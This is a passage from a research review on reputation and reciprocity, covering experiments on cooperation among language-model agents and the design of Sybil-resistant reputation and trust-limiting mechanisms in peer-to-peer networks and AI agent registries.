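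EigenTrust subtracts unsatisfactory downloads from satisfactory ones, but TrustFlow's basic version counts only how often an agent was hired and whether it was paid. A popular agent that does poor work can therefore keep gaining reputation unless its clients stop hiring it or report it through an optional complaint system. Old exchanges also keep their full weight, so an agent whose work has got worse keeps the reputation it earned before. Seliuchenko proposes discounting them in a later version.

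## How language-model agents respond to a partner's record

BitTorrent clients and Sen's couriers reciprocate because a programmer gave them a rule for it. A language-model agent often has no such rule. It receives a partner's history as text and interprets it, so only experiments can show whether it will return a favour. In some experiments, showing agents a partner's record took them from almost always refusing help to almost always giving it. In others, the record had little effect, or cooperation fell as the record grew.

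### Six models under six sets of rules

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, makes the broadest comparison. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. It includes no model from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 generations, so it leaves out the three newest models in Chen's study of favouritism, which shared evenly. The instructions told every model to maximise its own points in four games:

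- **Prisoner's dilemma:** helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2.
- **Public goods:** each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half before all three split it equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise the lower bidder receives the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder receives the lower number minus 2.
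- **Trust:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

In single games, the newer models nearly always refused. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in three of the four.

Tewolde and colleagues then added five mechanisms that should make cooperation worthwhile. In the first, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw their last three rounds together. In two others, agents got new random partners every round. They saw each partner's last three rounds, and in one of the two they also saw what that partner's own partners had done before.

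The last two mechanisms bind the players in advance. A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. It can help if both players delegate and refuse if only one does, so delegating is safe. A contract moves points between players according to what they do. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma requires any player who refuses to help to give the other player 2 points. An agent then earns 2 points by helping and 1 by refusing, whatever its partner does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

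The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone refuses and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fixed partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| New partners, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
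| New partners, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the first two games, these scores are also cooperation rates, because each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the total. In the trust game, however, the two players together receive 20 points if the first invests and 8 if it doesn't, whether or not the second shares. The score of 0.67 for short records therefore measures how often agents invested and doesn't directly measure how often their partners shared.

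Weak incentives don't explain the low scores. If players respond to a refusal by never cooperating again, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of another round is above 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods, and 0.625 in the trust game. The chance was 0.8, well above all of these thresholds. With a fixed partner, the agents also scored highest in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and did poorly in the traveller's dilemma, which has the lowest.

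Part of the shortfall came from the mix of models. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. With a fixed partner, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, so direct reciprocity worked almost perfectly once the weaker models had gone. With mediators or contracts, the score reached almost 1. Without any mechanism, it fell to 0.02. The researchers couldn't apply this method to the reputation games, so it's unclear whether scores there would also have risen.

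Mediators and contracts have an advantage over records because they settle the consequences before anyone acts, so an agent doesn't have to infer a partner's intentions from its past. But they need someone to enforce them, and in an open network with no central authority, agents may have only records.

### Less help for a partner that has just helped

Agents in the reputation games refused to cooperate 80% to 100% of the time when their partner had refused in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Under image scoring, the simplest of the reputation rules, a partner that has just cooperated should receive at least as much cooperation as a newcomer.

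Timing may account for some of this. Everyone started together, so agents met partners without a history only in the first round. By the time a partner had a record, the agent had often met players that refused. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the partner's record with the effect of the agent's own bad experiences. A cleaner test would add newcomers halfway through and compare how agents treat newcomers and established helpers in the same round.

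The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they didn't see a good record as something to reward. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' stated reasons. Reciprocity came up occasionally when agents had a fixed partner, but not in the reputation games, where 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players would do. The researchers suggest that free riding may look easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few agents refusing to cooperate may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone.

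The agents also did not respond to the chance of future rounds as the theory predicts. A good reputation is worth more when more rounds are likely, but in the prisoner's dilemma with short records, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.32.

The apparent harm from longer records is less certain. Short records had a higher average than long ones in all four games, but the margin was wide only in the trust game. Further tests on the prisoner's dilemma varied the number of visible rounds and the chance of another round, and long records did better in two of the five settings.

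### Gossip among strangers

Self-interested models can do much better with strangers than CoopEval suggests. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a donation game in which no two agents met twice. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. An agent could read everything others had posted before deciding whether to help. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

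| Share of decisions to help | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues proved that gossip makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents in this game but doesn't guarantee it. If agents care enough about later rounds (the threshold is again c/b), none gains by being the first to refuse. But universal refusal can also last, as it can between two agents that meet repeatedly. The results for Qwen and Gemini varied widely over five runs, which is consistent with some groups settling on helping and others on refusing.

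Their reasoning models also followed the incentives more closely than the models in CoopEval's reputation games did. They helped more when later rounds counted for more. When they knew which round would be the last, they mostly refused to help, even with gossip, as self-interested players should in theory. Some of the models without reasoning kept helping. However, the games were short, and each agent had only four turns as a donor.

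When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was the good signal. Even when told this, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip.

### Reputation with a choice of partner

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents also choose whom to deal with. After each meeting, an agent writes a sentence about its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep it as a contact. The agent also writes down how others probably see it. Agents that are pleased or displeased with a partner can gossip about it to another agent.

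The main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Half were told to be self-interested and half to be altruistic. They played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and invested money with one another. The table gives the cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
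| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off agents with bad reputations. Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Both reached 95% cooperation under the full system, compared with 10% and 25%, respectively, without it.

About 90% of the gossip in RepuNet's energy-saving scenario was positive, whereas people tend to pass on more criticism. But the tone can't have mattered much, because cooperation fell by only two to four percentage points when gossip was removed and agents had only the assessments they wrote from their own dealings. RepuNet is therefore stronger evidence that written judgements of known partners help cooperation than that reputation spreading among strangers does.

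### Reciprocating or repeating oneself

How an agent's next move depends on its partner's last one is more direct evidence of reciprocity than a high cooperation rate, which agents that always help would also produce. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, examined this in 200,000 decisions by five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model played ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

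Their method separates the influence of the two previous moves. Suppose an agent cooperates with these probabilities:

| | Partner cooperated last round | Partner refused last round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperated last round | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent refused last round | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Reciprocity is the difference between the column averages, 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own move, is the difference between the row averages, 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. A strict tit-for-tat agent would have a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0.

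In all five models, persistence was greater than reciprocity, though only modestly for Claude. Four models still cooperated somewhat more after their partner had cooperated, while Qwen cooperated less.

This finding is better evidence that agents stick to a policy than that they copy their own last move. Han and colleagues told half the agents that they were cooperative and half that they were selfish. If one group always cooperated and the other never did, the combined data would show a persistence of 1 even though no agent looked at any history. Under either explanation, a partner's latest move influences agents less than tit-for-tat requires.

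Pairs of agents can also reach an agreement without trading concessions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 pairs of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, which chose among nine locations. More distant locations offered larger rewards but carried a higher risk of attack. Each agent first learned the task alone, with a persona that made it cautious, neutral or bold. In the joint rounds, each pair went to the midpoint between the two agents' choices and shared the result equally.

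Cautious and bold agents moved towards each other when paired, as people had done in the same task. But the agents responded far less than people, if at all, to their partner's latest step. The measured effect was −0.147 for people and −0.016 for agents (standard error 0.010), and the agents' effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A negative number means that when one partner moved closer, the other moved to meet it. Agents also reacted much less than people to how far apart the partners were.

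An agent can shift towards its partner's usual choice and stay there, which produces a compromise with no back-and-forth. Okada and colleagues' task tests only one kind of reciprocity, since the partners always shared the same payoff and neither could exploit the other. The study also used a single model from 2024, and its assigned personas may have made it less flexible.

### Longer memories and less cooperation

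In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found that showing agents more history could destroy cooperation. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat surface, where the agents could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours. The agents had randomly assigned personality scores and instructions to maximise their own payoff. Every agent could see what its neighbours were currently doing, and the researchers varied how many past rounds with each neighbour it could also see.

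| Past rounds visible | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Without memory, agents gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators. When they remembered one round, groups kept forming and collapsing. When they remembered three, they scattered and refused almost everyone they met. In their explanations, the agents also interpreted the history more negatively as it grew longer, even early in the run.

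Two features of the simulation made memory especially harmful. An agent had to treat all its neighbours the same way in any round, so it couldn't punish one without also refusing the rest. The simulation also reversed 3% of moves at random. Among 18 neighbours that all mean to cooperate, the chance that at least one appears to refuse is about 42% in one round and 81% over three. An agent that stops cooperating after any refusal on record will therefore stop much more often when it remembers more rounds.

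When Hishiki and colleagues left out the assigned personalities, longer memory still had a negative effect, but most agents kept cooperating. The personalities probably led to more real refusals in the records, since agents with low agreeableness scores cooperated less.

Memory appears to do little harm when an agent has only one partner to remember. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, agents with a fixed partner scored 0.85 when they could see two past rounds, 0.77 with three and 0.85 with four.

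### Which differences in design matter

The next table compares the four studies that gave agents records in a prisoner's dilemma or a donation game. For CoopEval, it covers only the games with new partners.

| | How agents meet | What the record looks like | Stated goal | Models in a group | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Random partners | Log of coded moves and points | Own points | Several | 36% to 41% |
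| Zhu and colleagues | Random partners, never twice | Public written judgements | Own payoff | One | 60% to 100% |
| Ren and colleagues | Chosen partners | Private written judgements and scores, plus gossip | Half selfish, half altruistic | One | 93% |
| Hishiki and colleagues | Neighbours, free to move away | Log of moves and payoffs | Own payoff | One | 8% with three rounds |

Partner choice can't fully explain the cooperation. Agents in the gossip study cooperated at high rates without it, and the agents that could move away from bad neighbours stopped cooperating anyway. In RepuNet, agents without reputation or gossip still interacted through a network of contacts, but only 9% of their moves were cooperative. Choice may still strengthen the effect of a good record, as it did in Roberts's simulations. The RepuNet results can't show whether it does, because Ren and colleagues never combined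 the system's reputations with randomly assigned partners.

Stated goals also can't explain the gap between CoopEval and the gossip study, since both asked agents to pursue their own payoff. They may have helped in RepuNet, where half the agents were told to be altruistic. But a persona doesn't reliably have the intended effect. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told that they were selfish.

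The form of the record may better explain the difference. CoopEval gave the moves neutral codes such as A0 and A1, so an agent had to work out from the payoffs which move was cooperative, then read a nested log to judge its partner. In the two studies where reputation worked, the agent or another agent had already put a judgement into words. When the gossip study replaced those words with a single digit, its agents cooperated less. Even irrelevant details of presentation can affect cooperation. In the study by Han and colleagues, Grok's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% depending only on whether the same penalties appeared as fractions, small numbers or thousands.

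A coded log can't be the only problem, however, because CoopEval also used one with fixed partners, and those agents cooperated 77% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. This may be because an agent with a fixed partner can see how the partner responded to its own moves. A stranger's log shows how the stranger treated someone else, and the agent has to decide whether that treatment was deserved.

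The mix of models is the other strong candidate explanation. In CoopEval's reputation games, a model that usually cooperates keeps meeting models that don't. In the gossip study and RepuNet, all the agents ran on the same model, so once one agent found a reason to cooperate, the others were likely to find it too. The jump from 0.59 to 0.99 with fixed partners shows how much the mix can matter.

Differences between models are harder to judge, because no model appeared in both CoopEval and the gossip study. The choice of model clearly has some effect, since cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% across models under identical gossip rules. But the models that cooperated with strangers in the gossip study were mostly older than those that didn't in CoopEval, so greater capability is unlikely to explain why they cooperated.

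Rerunning CoopEval's reputation games with one change at a time would separate these causes. One version would use a single model throughout, another would replace the coded log with a written judgement of the same moves, and a third would let agents pick their partners. If the written judgement alone raised cooperation, designers could help agents use records by presenting the records differently. If only the single-model version did, the problem would be harder to solve in open networks, which can't control which models their members run.

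## False identities: escaping a bad record and inventing a good one

An open network can't control how many names its members use. Stannat (2020), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms in P2P Networks*, points out that a reputation mechanism needs permanent, unique identities. Members can undermine permanence by returning under a new name, known as whitewashing, or uniqueness by secretly running several identities at once, known as Sybil identities.

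### What free names cost newcomers

Whitewashing helps a known cheat only if the network treats newcomers better than known cheats. A network can remove that advantage by treating the two alike, as OurGrid does with its zero floor, but honest newcomers then get the treatment meant for cheats. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argued that a community can't avoid penalizing honest newcomers if anyone can freely take a new name.

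The donation game shows how large the cost has to be. Suppose agents meet a random partner in every round, everyone can see everyone's record, and an agent stays for another round with probability w. Established agents help one another. At a newcomer's first meeting, the newcomer has to help, but its partner refuses to help in return with probability p. An established agent that cheats saves c. If it stays, it comes back under a new name and loses p × b on average at its next meeting. Cheating doesn't pay if

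w × p × b ≥ c, which means p ≥ c/(w × b).

The table uses the file-sharing values, b = 7 and c = 1.

| Chance of staying another round | Expected rounds | Share of newcomers refused | Newcomer's loss, as a share of what it would otherwise earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 29% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 71% | 67% |

The initial disadvantage for newcomers matters little to them in a network whose members stay for a long time, but it removes much of the reason to join a network where most members leave after a round or two.

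Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" like this. If nobody made mistakes, a community could welcome every newcomer and deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheated. When members do make mistakes, one of them would soon trigger the threat. The adaptive policy of Feldman and colleagues helps strangers about as often as earlier strangers gave help, so it treats newcomers better when there are fewer cheats, but it still sometimes refuses help to honest newcomers because others cheated before them.

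An entry fee is another way to make a new name expensive. In the example, a fee of c/w would deter cheating as effectively as the refusals do, and established agents could then trust newcomers from the start. A newcomer would pay as much as it would have lost through refusals. The network would lose less, because somebody receives the fee, while a refused favour benefits only the agent that refuses it.

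But the fee has to match what a cheat could gain. If one betrayal can bring in 100, a fee of 1 won't deter it, while a fee of 100 also keeps out honest agents that expect to earn less than that. Friedman and Resnick note that fees replace one inefficiency with another because they exclude participants with little to gain.

Their other proposal is to give people free names that they can't replace. An intermediary that knows who people are would issue each person one name per community. It would use a blind signature, a cryptographic method of signing something without seeing it, so it couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. A cheat would stay anonymous but couldn't start again in that community under a new name. With software agents, each name would have to belong to an owner rather than an agent, because an owner can start any number of agents.

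### Why an open network can't count its members

A network can stop members from replacing their names only if it has an authority that can tell one person from another. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that a network without such an authority can't prevent one member from posing as several (a Sybil attack), except under unrealistic assumptions about members' resources and coordination.

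A network without an authority can test whether each identity has its own resources, such as computing power. Suppose it requires every identity to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. An attacker with a machine 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 members. If the network made the puzzle harder, honest members with slow machines would fail.

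Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker with one laptop can pass it once a minute and collect 1,440 identities in a day. The puzzle in Benet's design for IPFS therefore requires computation for each identity but doesn't cap how many one party can have.

Members could instead vouch for newcomers. But if a network accepts anyone that three existing members recommend, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others.

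### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no reputation rule can stop false identities from gaining by vouching for one another if it looks only at the pattern of members' opinions and ignores who the members are. The only exceptions are trivial rules, such as giving everyone the same score.

The proof uses a simple attack. In the EigenTrust example with three peers, A had the highest score and C the lowest. Suppose C creates three false identities, A′, B′ and C′, and gives them the same opinions of one another as A, B and C have. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a rule that ignores names must give A′ the same score as A. C now controls an identity tied for first place without having helped any other peer.

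EigenTrust itself takes names into account, since it treats A as a pre-trusted peer. Its calculation starts from A and follows opinions outwards. No real peer has an opinion of A′, B′ or C′, so all three score 0.

### Why a chosen viewpoint helps

Maximum flow also starts from the agent doing the judging, so a false identity's score cannot exceed the total capacity of the links from real agents to its group.

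Cheng and Friedman distinguished between an agent's score and its rank. When maximum flow determines the scores, an attacker cannot raise its own score with false identities, but it can use them to lower another agent's score and so improve its rank. Suppose judge J has a trust of 5 in X and 3 in K, X has a trust of 4 in R, and K has a trust of 3 in R. The maximum flow from J is 5 to X and 4 + 3 = 7 to R, so R ranks higher. If X moves its recommendation of R to a false identity that nobody trusts, J's trust no longer reaches R through X. R's score falls to 3 while X's stays at 5, so X now ranks higher.

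The attack fails if the rule uses only the best single path instead of adding the paths. R then scores 4 through X and 3 through K, so its score is 4, already below X's 5. No path through X can give R a higher score than X has, so X can't overtake anyone by cutting such a path.

### Credit that can be spent only once

*A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks* presented a system based on the best-path rule in 2009. Each peer records what each neighbour has done for it and what it still owes that neighbour. A peer can transfer its credit along a chain of these accounts and use it with a peer it has never helped.

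Suppose A has given B 10 units of service, B has given C 6, and A now wants something from C.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| B owes A | 10 | 4 |
| C owes B | 6 | 0 |
| C owes A | 0 | 6 |

The smallest account in the chain limits the transfer to 6. No agent's overall balance changes. A is still owed 10 in total, C still owes 6, and B still owes 4 more than it is owed. A can then spend its 6 units with C, which gives priority to requests backed by credit.

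An attacker can invent any number of debts among its own identities, but it can draw on real peers only for what they owe it. If it has earned 10 units, it can give 50 identities a fifth of a unit each. The identities can't all spend the same 10 units, because spending reduces the account.

A peer without credit gets only spare capacity. Newcomers start with no credit, just like known free riders, so a free rider gains nothing by changing its name. A whitewasher has to build up credit again under every new name, while an honest peer has to do so only once.

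Each transfer uses up several accounts and creates only one, so the network gradually loses its ability to make transfers. The design restores it by letting peers in a ring extend credit to one another. Two strangers start with a small limit, τ, and each increase requires more repaid service than the last. A peer must repay τ to raise its limit to 2τ, a total of 10τ to reach 5τ, and a total of 45τ to reach 10τ.

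This starting credit weakens the argument against Sybil identities. The argument depends on the links between the attacker and real peers staying fixed, but a peer that gives credit to strangers creates such a link for each new name. An attacker with 1,000 names could ask for τ under each, so a network where peers can create names freely has to keep τ very small. The simulations included freeloaders, which got consistently worse service than peers that reciprocated, but no Sybil identities.

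### What it means to tolerate an attack

Maximum flow limits the score of each false identity but not their total. Suppose an attacker has earned a score of 10 and links itself strongly to 50 false identities. The rule calculates the flow to each one separately and counts the same 10 units every time, so the identities have a total score of 500. This matters if the network distributes rewards in proportion to scores, or if each identity can ask for help.

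Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, set out to limit the total. They don't try to identify false identities or exclude them. They call a system Sybil tolerant if

(reputation of the false identities) / (reputation the attacker earned through real work)

stays below a fixed limit however many identities the attacker adds. A limit of 1.5, for example, would mean that the false identities could add at most 1.5 points for every point the attacker had earned.

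MeritRank scores agents by random walks that start from the judge and follow positive feedback from one agent to the next. Nasrulin and colleagues consider three ways to arrange false identities:

- **Side by side:** The attacker links to many identities at once, as in the example of 50. MeritRank divides each agent's feedback by its total, so the 50 identities share the walks that reach the attacker.
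- **In a chain:** The attacker links to one identity, which links to the next, and so on. MeritRank ends every walk with probability α at each step. If α is 0.4, the first false identity gets 60% as many walks as the attacker, the second gets 36%, and the third about 22%. An endless chain adds 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the attacker's own score.
- **In a loop:** Two identities link back to each other, so a walk passes through them again and again. This inflates scores in rules such as PageRank, which count every visit. A rule that counts each agent only once per walk avoids the problem.

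A lower α lets attackers gain more. At 0.1, the endless chain would add nine times the attacker's score. But a high α makes it harder to learn about distant honest agents, because with α at 0.4 only 13% of walks last more than four steps.

MeritRank can also lower an agent's score when nearly all walks to it pass through a single intermediary. This greatly reduces the scores of false identities, which often depend on one link to the real network. But an honest newcomer with only one satisfied customer would lose as much of its score.

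The researchers tested these rules on three years of posts, likes and votes by 2,057 users on the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that manages a digital currency. The attacker was one of the ten users with the highest reputation and added false identities every week. Ending walks early capped the attacker's gain. The reduction for single intermediaries lowered the gain further and distorted honest users' scores less.

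Discounting old feedback made the attack more profitable, because it gave more weight to recent feedback, which the attacker could always produce by adding new identities. An agent that discounts its own old records to detect a failing partner doesn't have this problem, because nobody else can add entries to those records.

#### Choosing partners with MeritRank

In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023), Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse had peers use MeritRank to choose partners. Each peer reserves most of its connections for peers with good scores and the rest for strangers, so newcomers can start building a record. In one simulated version of the Bitcoin network, the split was 100 to 25.

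They then let false identities make up as much as 67% of the network. If the identities vouched only for the attacker, its rank didn't change. If they also kept up their own connections with honest peers, the attacker and its identities ranked 12% higher on average than they deserved, a modest gain for running a large number of working peers.

Data from Tribler, the BitTorrent client that had earlier used maximum flow, show the drawback of this protection. Over a year, the researchers recorded exchanges among 27,259 peers. The median peer had dealt with only one other, and a peer could rank only 600 to 1,000 others on average. Almost no one else in the network could tell an honest peer with years of good service from a newly invented identity.

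### Three public registries of AI agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them, when it had been in use for less than four months. The study covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from late January or early February 2026 to May 13. The standard's third registry, for independent checks on agents' work, wasn't yet running on any of them.

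| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
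| Feedback that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are little more than names. On Ethereum, 53% had never supplied the address of a file describing them. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but most of the descriptions came from a single template for an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". The small shares in the second row probably overstate how many agents work, because the researchers checked that a file listed a service but didn't test whether the service worked.

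#### How little a reputation costs

Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent, without proving they have used it. An owner can get around the ban on owners by funding a new account and rating the agent from there.

The researchers also checked whether reviewers might have been real customers who hadn't attached proof. On Base, they looked for payments of the type that x402, a payment system for AI agents, produces. They found no such payment from 93.8% of reviewers to anyone during the study.

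The standard hardly limits the size of a rating, so one record can move a simple average anywhere. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. If ratings couldn't go above 100, an attacker who wanted to raise an average m of n ratings to a target t would need

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. On all three chains, the median agent needed just one.

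On Base, that one record would cost about a quarter of a cent. Agents there whose incoming payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times as much.

The study recommends using the median rating instead of the average. A median stops one extreme rating from deciding the result, but it doesn't help much when ratings are this cheap. Five false ratings are enough to control the median when there are four honest ones, and on Base they would cost less than 2 cents. The study also proposes changes that address the low cost directly, by requiring proof of a real transaction and by making influence more expensive as more money depends on the score.

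The standard does let an agent count only the ratings of reviewers it trusts, because the caller of its summary function names the reviewers to include. But the agent first needs a way to decide which reviewers to trust, and the study found that the separate systems meant to assess reviewers didn't exist yet.

#### How the Sybil flag could be wrong

To flag reviewers, the researchers traced the account that first funded each one, then the account that had first funded that account, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding led back to the same source as one coordinated group.

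This can link unrelated people. A currency exchange may send thousands of customers their first funds, so they would all share a source. The researchers excluded funding by smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, but exchanges often pay customers from ordinary accounts. The study gives no error rate for the flag.

The flag can also miss real attackers if they fund each account from a different source or through a contract. On Base, the researchers found one operator that used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more.

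On Base, 92.6% of the records with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without proof. The researchers conclude that such proofs are worthless because nobody checks them, yet they had matched 669 of these records to real payments. The data don't show whether operators paid their own agents to make the feedback look genuine or the flag caught real customers.

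Other evidence suggests that much of the feedback is automated. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the chain's total. The reviewers gave the same score, 70, in 73% of these records.

They may not be attempts to promote anyone either. When an agent on that chain also had feedback from other reviewers, the flagged feedback typically lowered its score by about 9 points. On Ethereum, the flagged feedback raised scores by 11 points, and by 16 among agents that listed a service, which looks much more like promotion. On Base, the typical difference was close to zero.

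The case against using these scores would hold even if every flagged reviewer were honest, because at least 98.7% of the records on each chain have no evidence of a transaction behind them, and anyone could outweigh them for a few cents.

### AgentValve: limiting how much a false reputation can steal

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) start from these findings and ask how much money an agent could lose by trusting a false reputation. In their system, each link between agents records how much one will risk on the other. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of links, or several chains together, can cover the whole price. A contract on the blockchain checks this and reserves the amount on those links until the buyer reports the result.

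Suppose E has a link of 20 to B, B has a link of 8 to C, and E pays C 5 for a job. The table shows the capacity available on each link.

| | E to B | B to C | E to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| While the job is unresolved | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| E is satisfied | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| E is neutral or doesn't report in time | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| E reports a bad result | 15 | 3 | 0 |

Every payment from an honest buyer to a cheat has to cross a link from an honest agent to the cheat's group. If the capacities of those links add up to 20, honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time. The limit is the same whether the group has 4 identities or 10,000, because they all share those links and the reservation stops two payments from using the same capacity.

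#### How newcomers and hostile buyers fit in

A few agents chosen in advance, called TrustRoots, provide the first links. A new seller can buy a link from one of them for a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's size, so the fee grows with the amount the seller could steal. A cheat that pays 5 and steals 5 gains nothing, and repeating this under 100 names doesn't help. An honest seller pays the same fee, but satisfied customers then add to its capacity for free.

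An attacker could also act as a buyer, paying through honest agents and then reporting bad results to use up the trust between them. It first has to gain links into the honest part of the network by buying from honest sellers and reporting that it was satisfied. Zhang and colleagues also limit the length of each chain. With a limit of six links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest sellers can destroy at most five dollars of trust between honest agents. The attacker doesn't necessarily lose that dollar, because it receives a service in return.

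#### What the limit assumes

The TrustRoots and the buyers' reports have to be honest, and the reports have to arrive before a deadline. If a buyer doesn't notice in time that it has been cheated, the system releases the reserved capacity as if nothing had gone wrong. A seller with a link of 5 could then steal 5, wait for the deadline and steal 5 again. The limit therefore caps the money at risk at any one moment, not the total lost over months. A longer deadline would catch more fraud, but it would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

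Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk stayed the same. Two simpler rules, which added up everyone's positive feedback, allowed 10,000 times as much to be at risk. These results follow from how the rules work, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies them correctly.

It is less certain that honest agents could still do business. The researchers built a network from Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents, treating every past payment as a satisfactory exchange. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, but chains of links connected only 1.8% of possible buyer–seller pairs. Even among connected pairs, the system approved only half of 100 trial payments under the loosest limits tested, and most of the rest were too large for any combination of chains. In artificial networks with six links per agent, it approved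 nearly all payments when each could use two chains of up to ten links.

The real network also depended heavily on a few links. Removing the busiest link cut off about 12% of the connected pairs. Links through TrustRoots would help strangers reach each other, but the network would then depend more on the TrustRoots and on how much they are willing to risk.

Approving a payment over a direct link cost between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, and longer chains cost more. Most payments might need only a direct link, since 87% of payments in the Ethereum data went to someone the payer had already paid. After one satisfactory purchase, a buyer can pay that seller up to the same amount without relying on anyone else's trust.

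## False reports, collusion and betrayal by agents with real records

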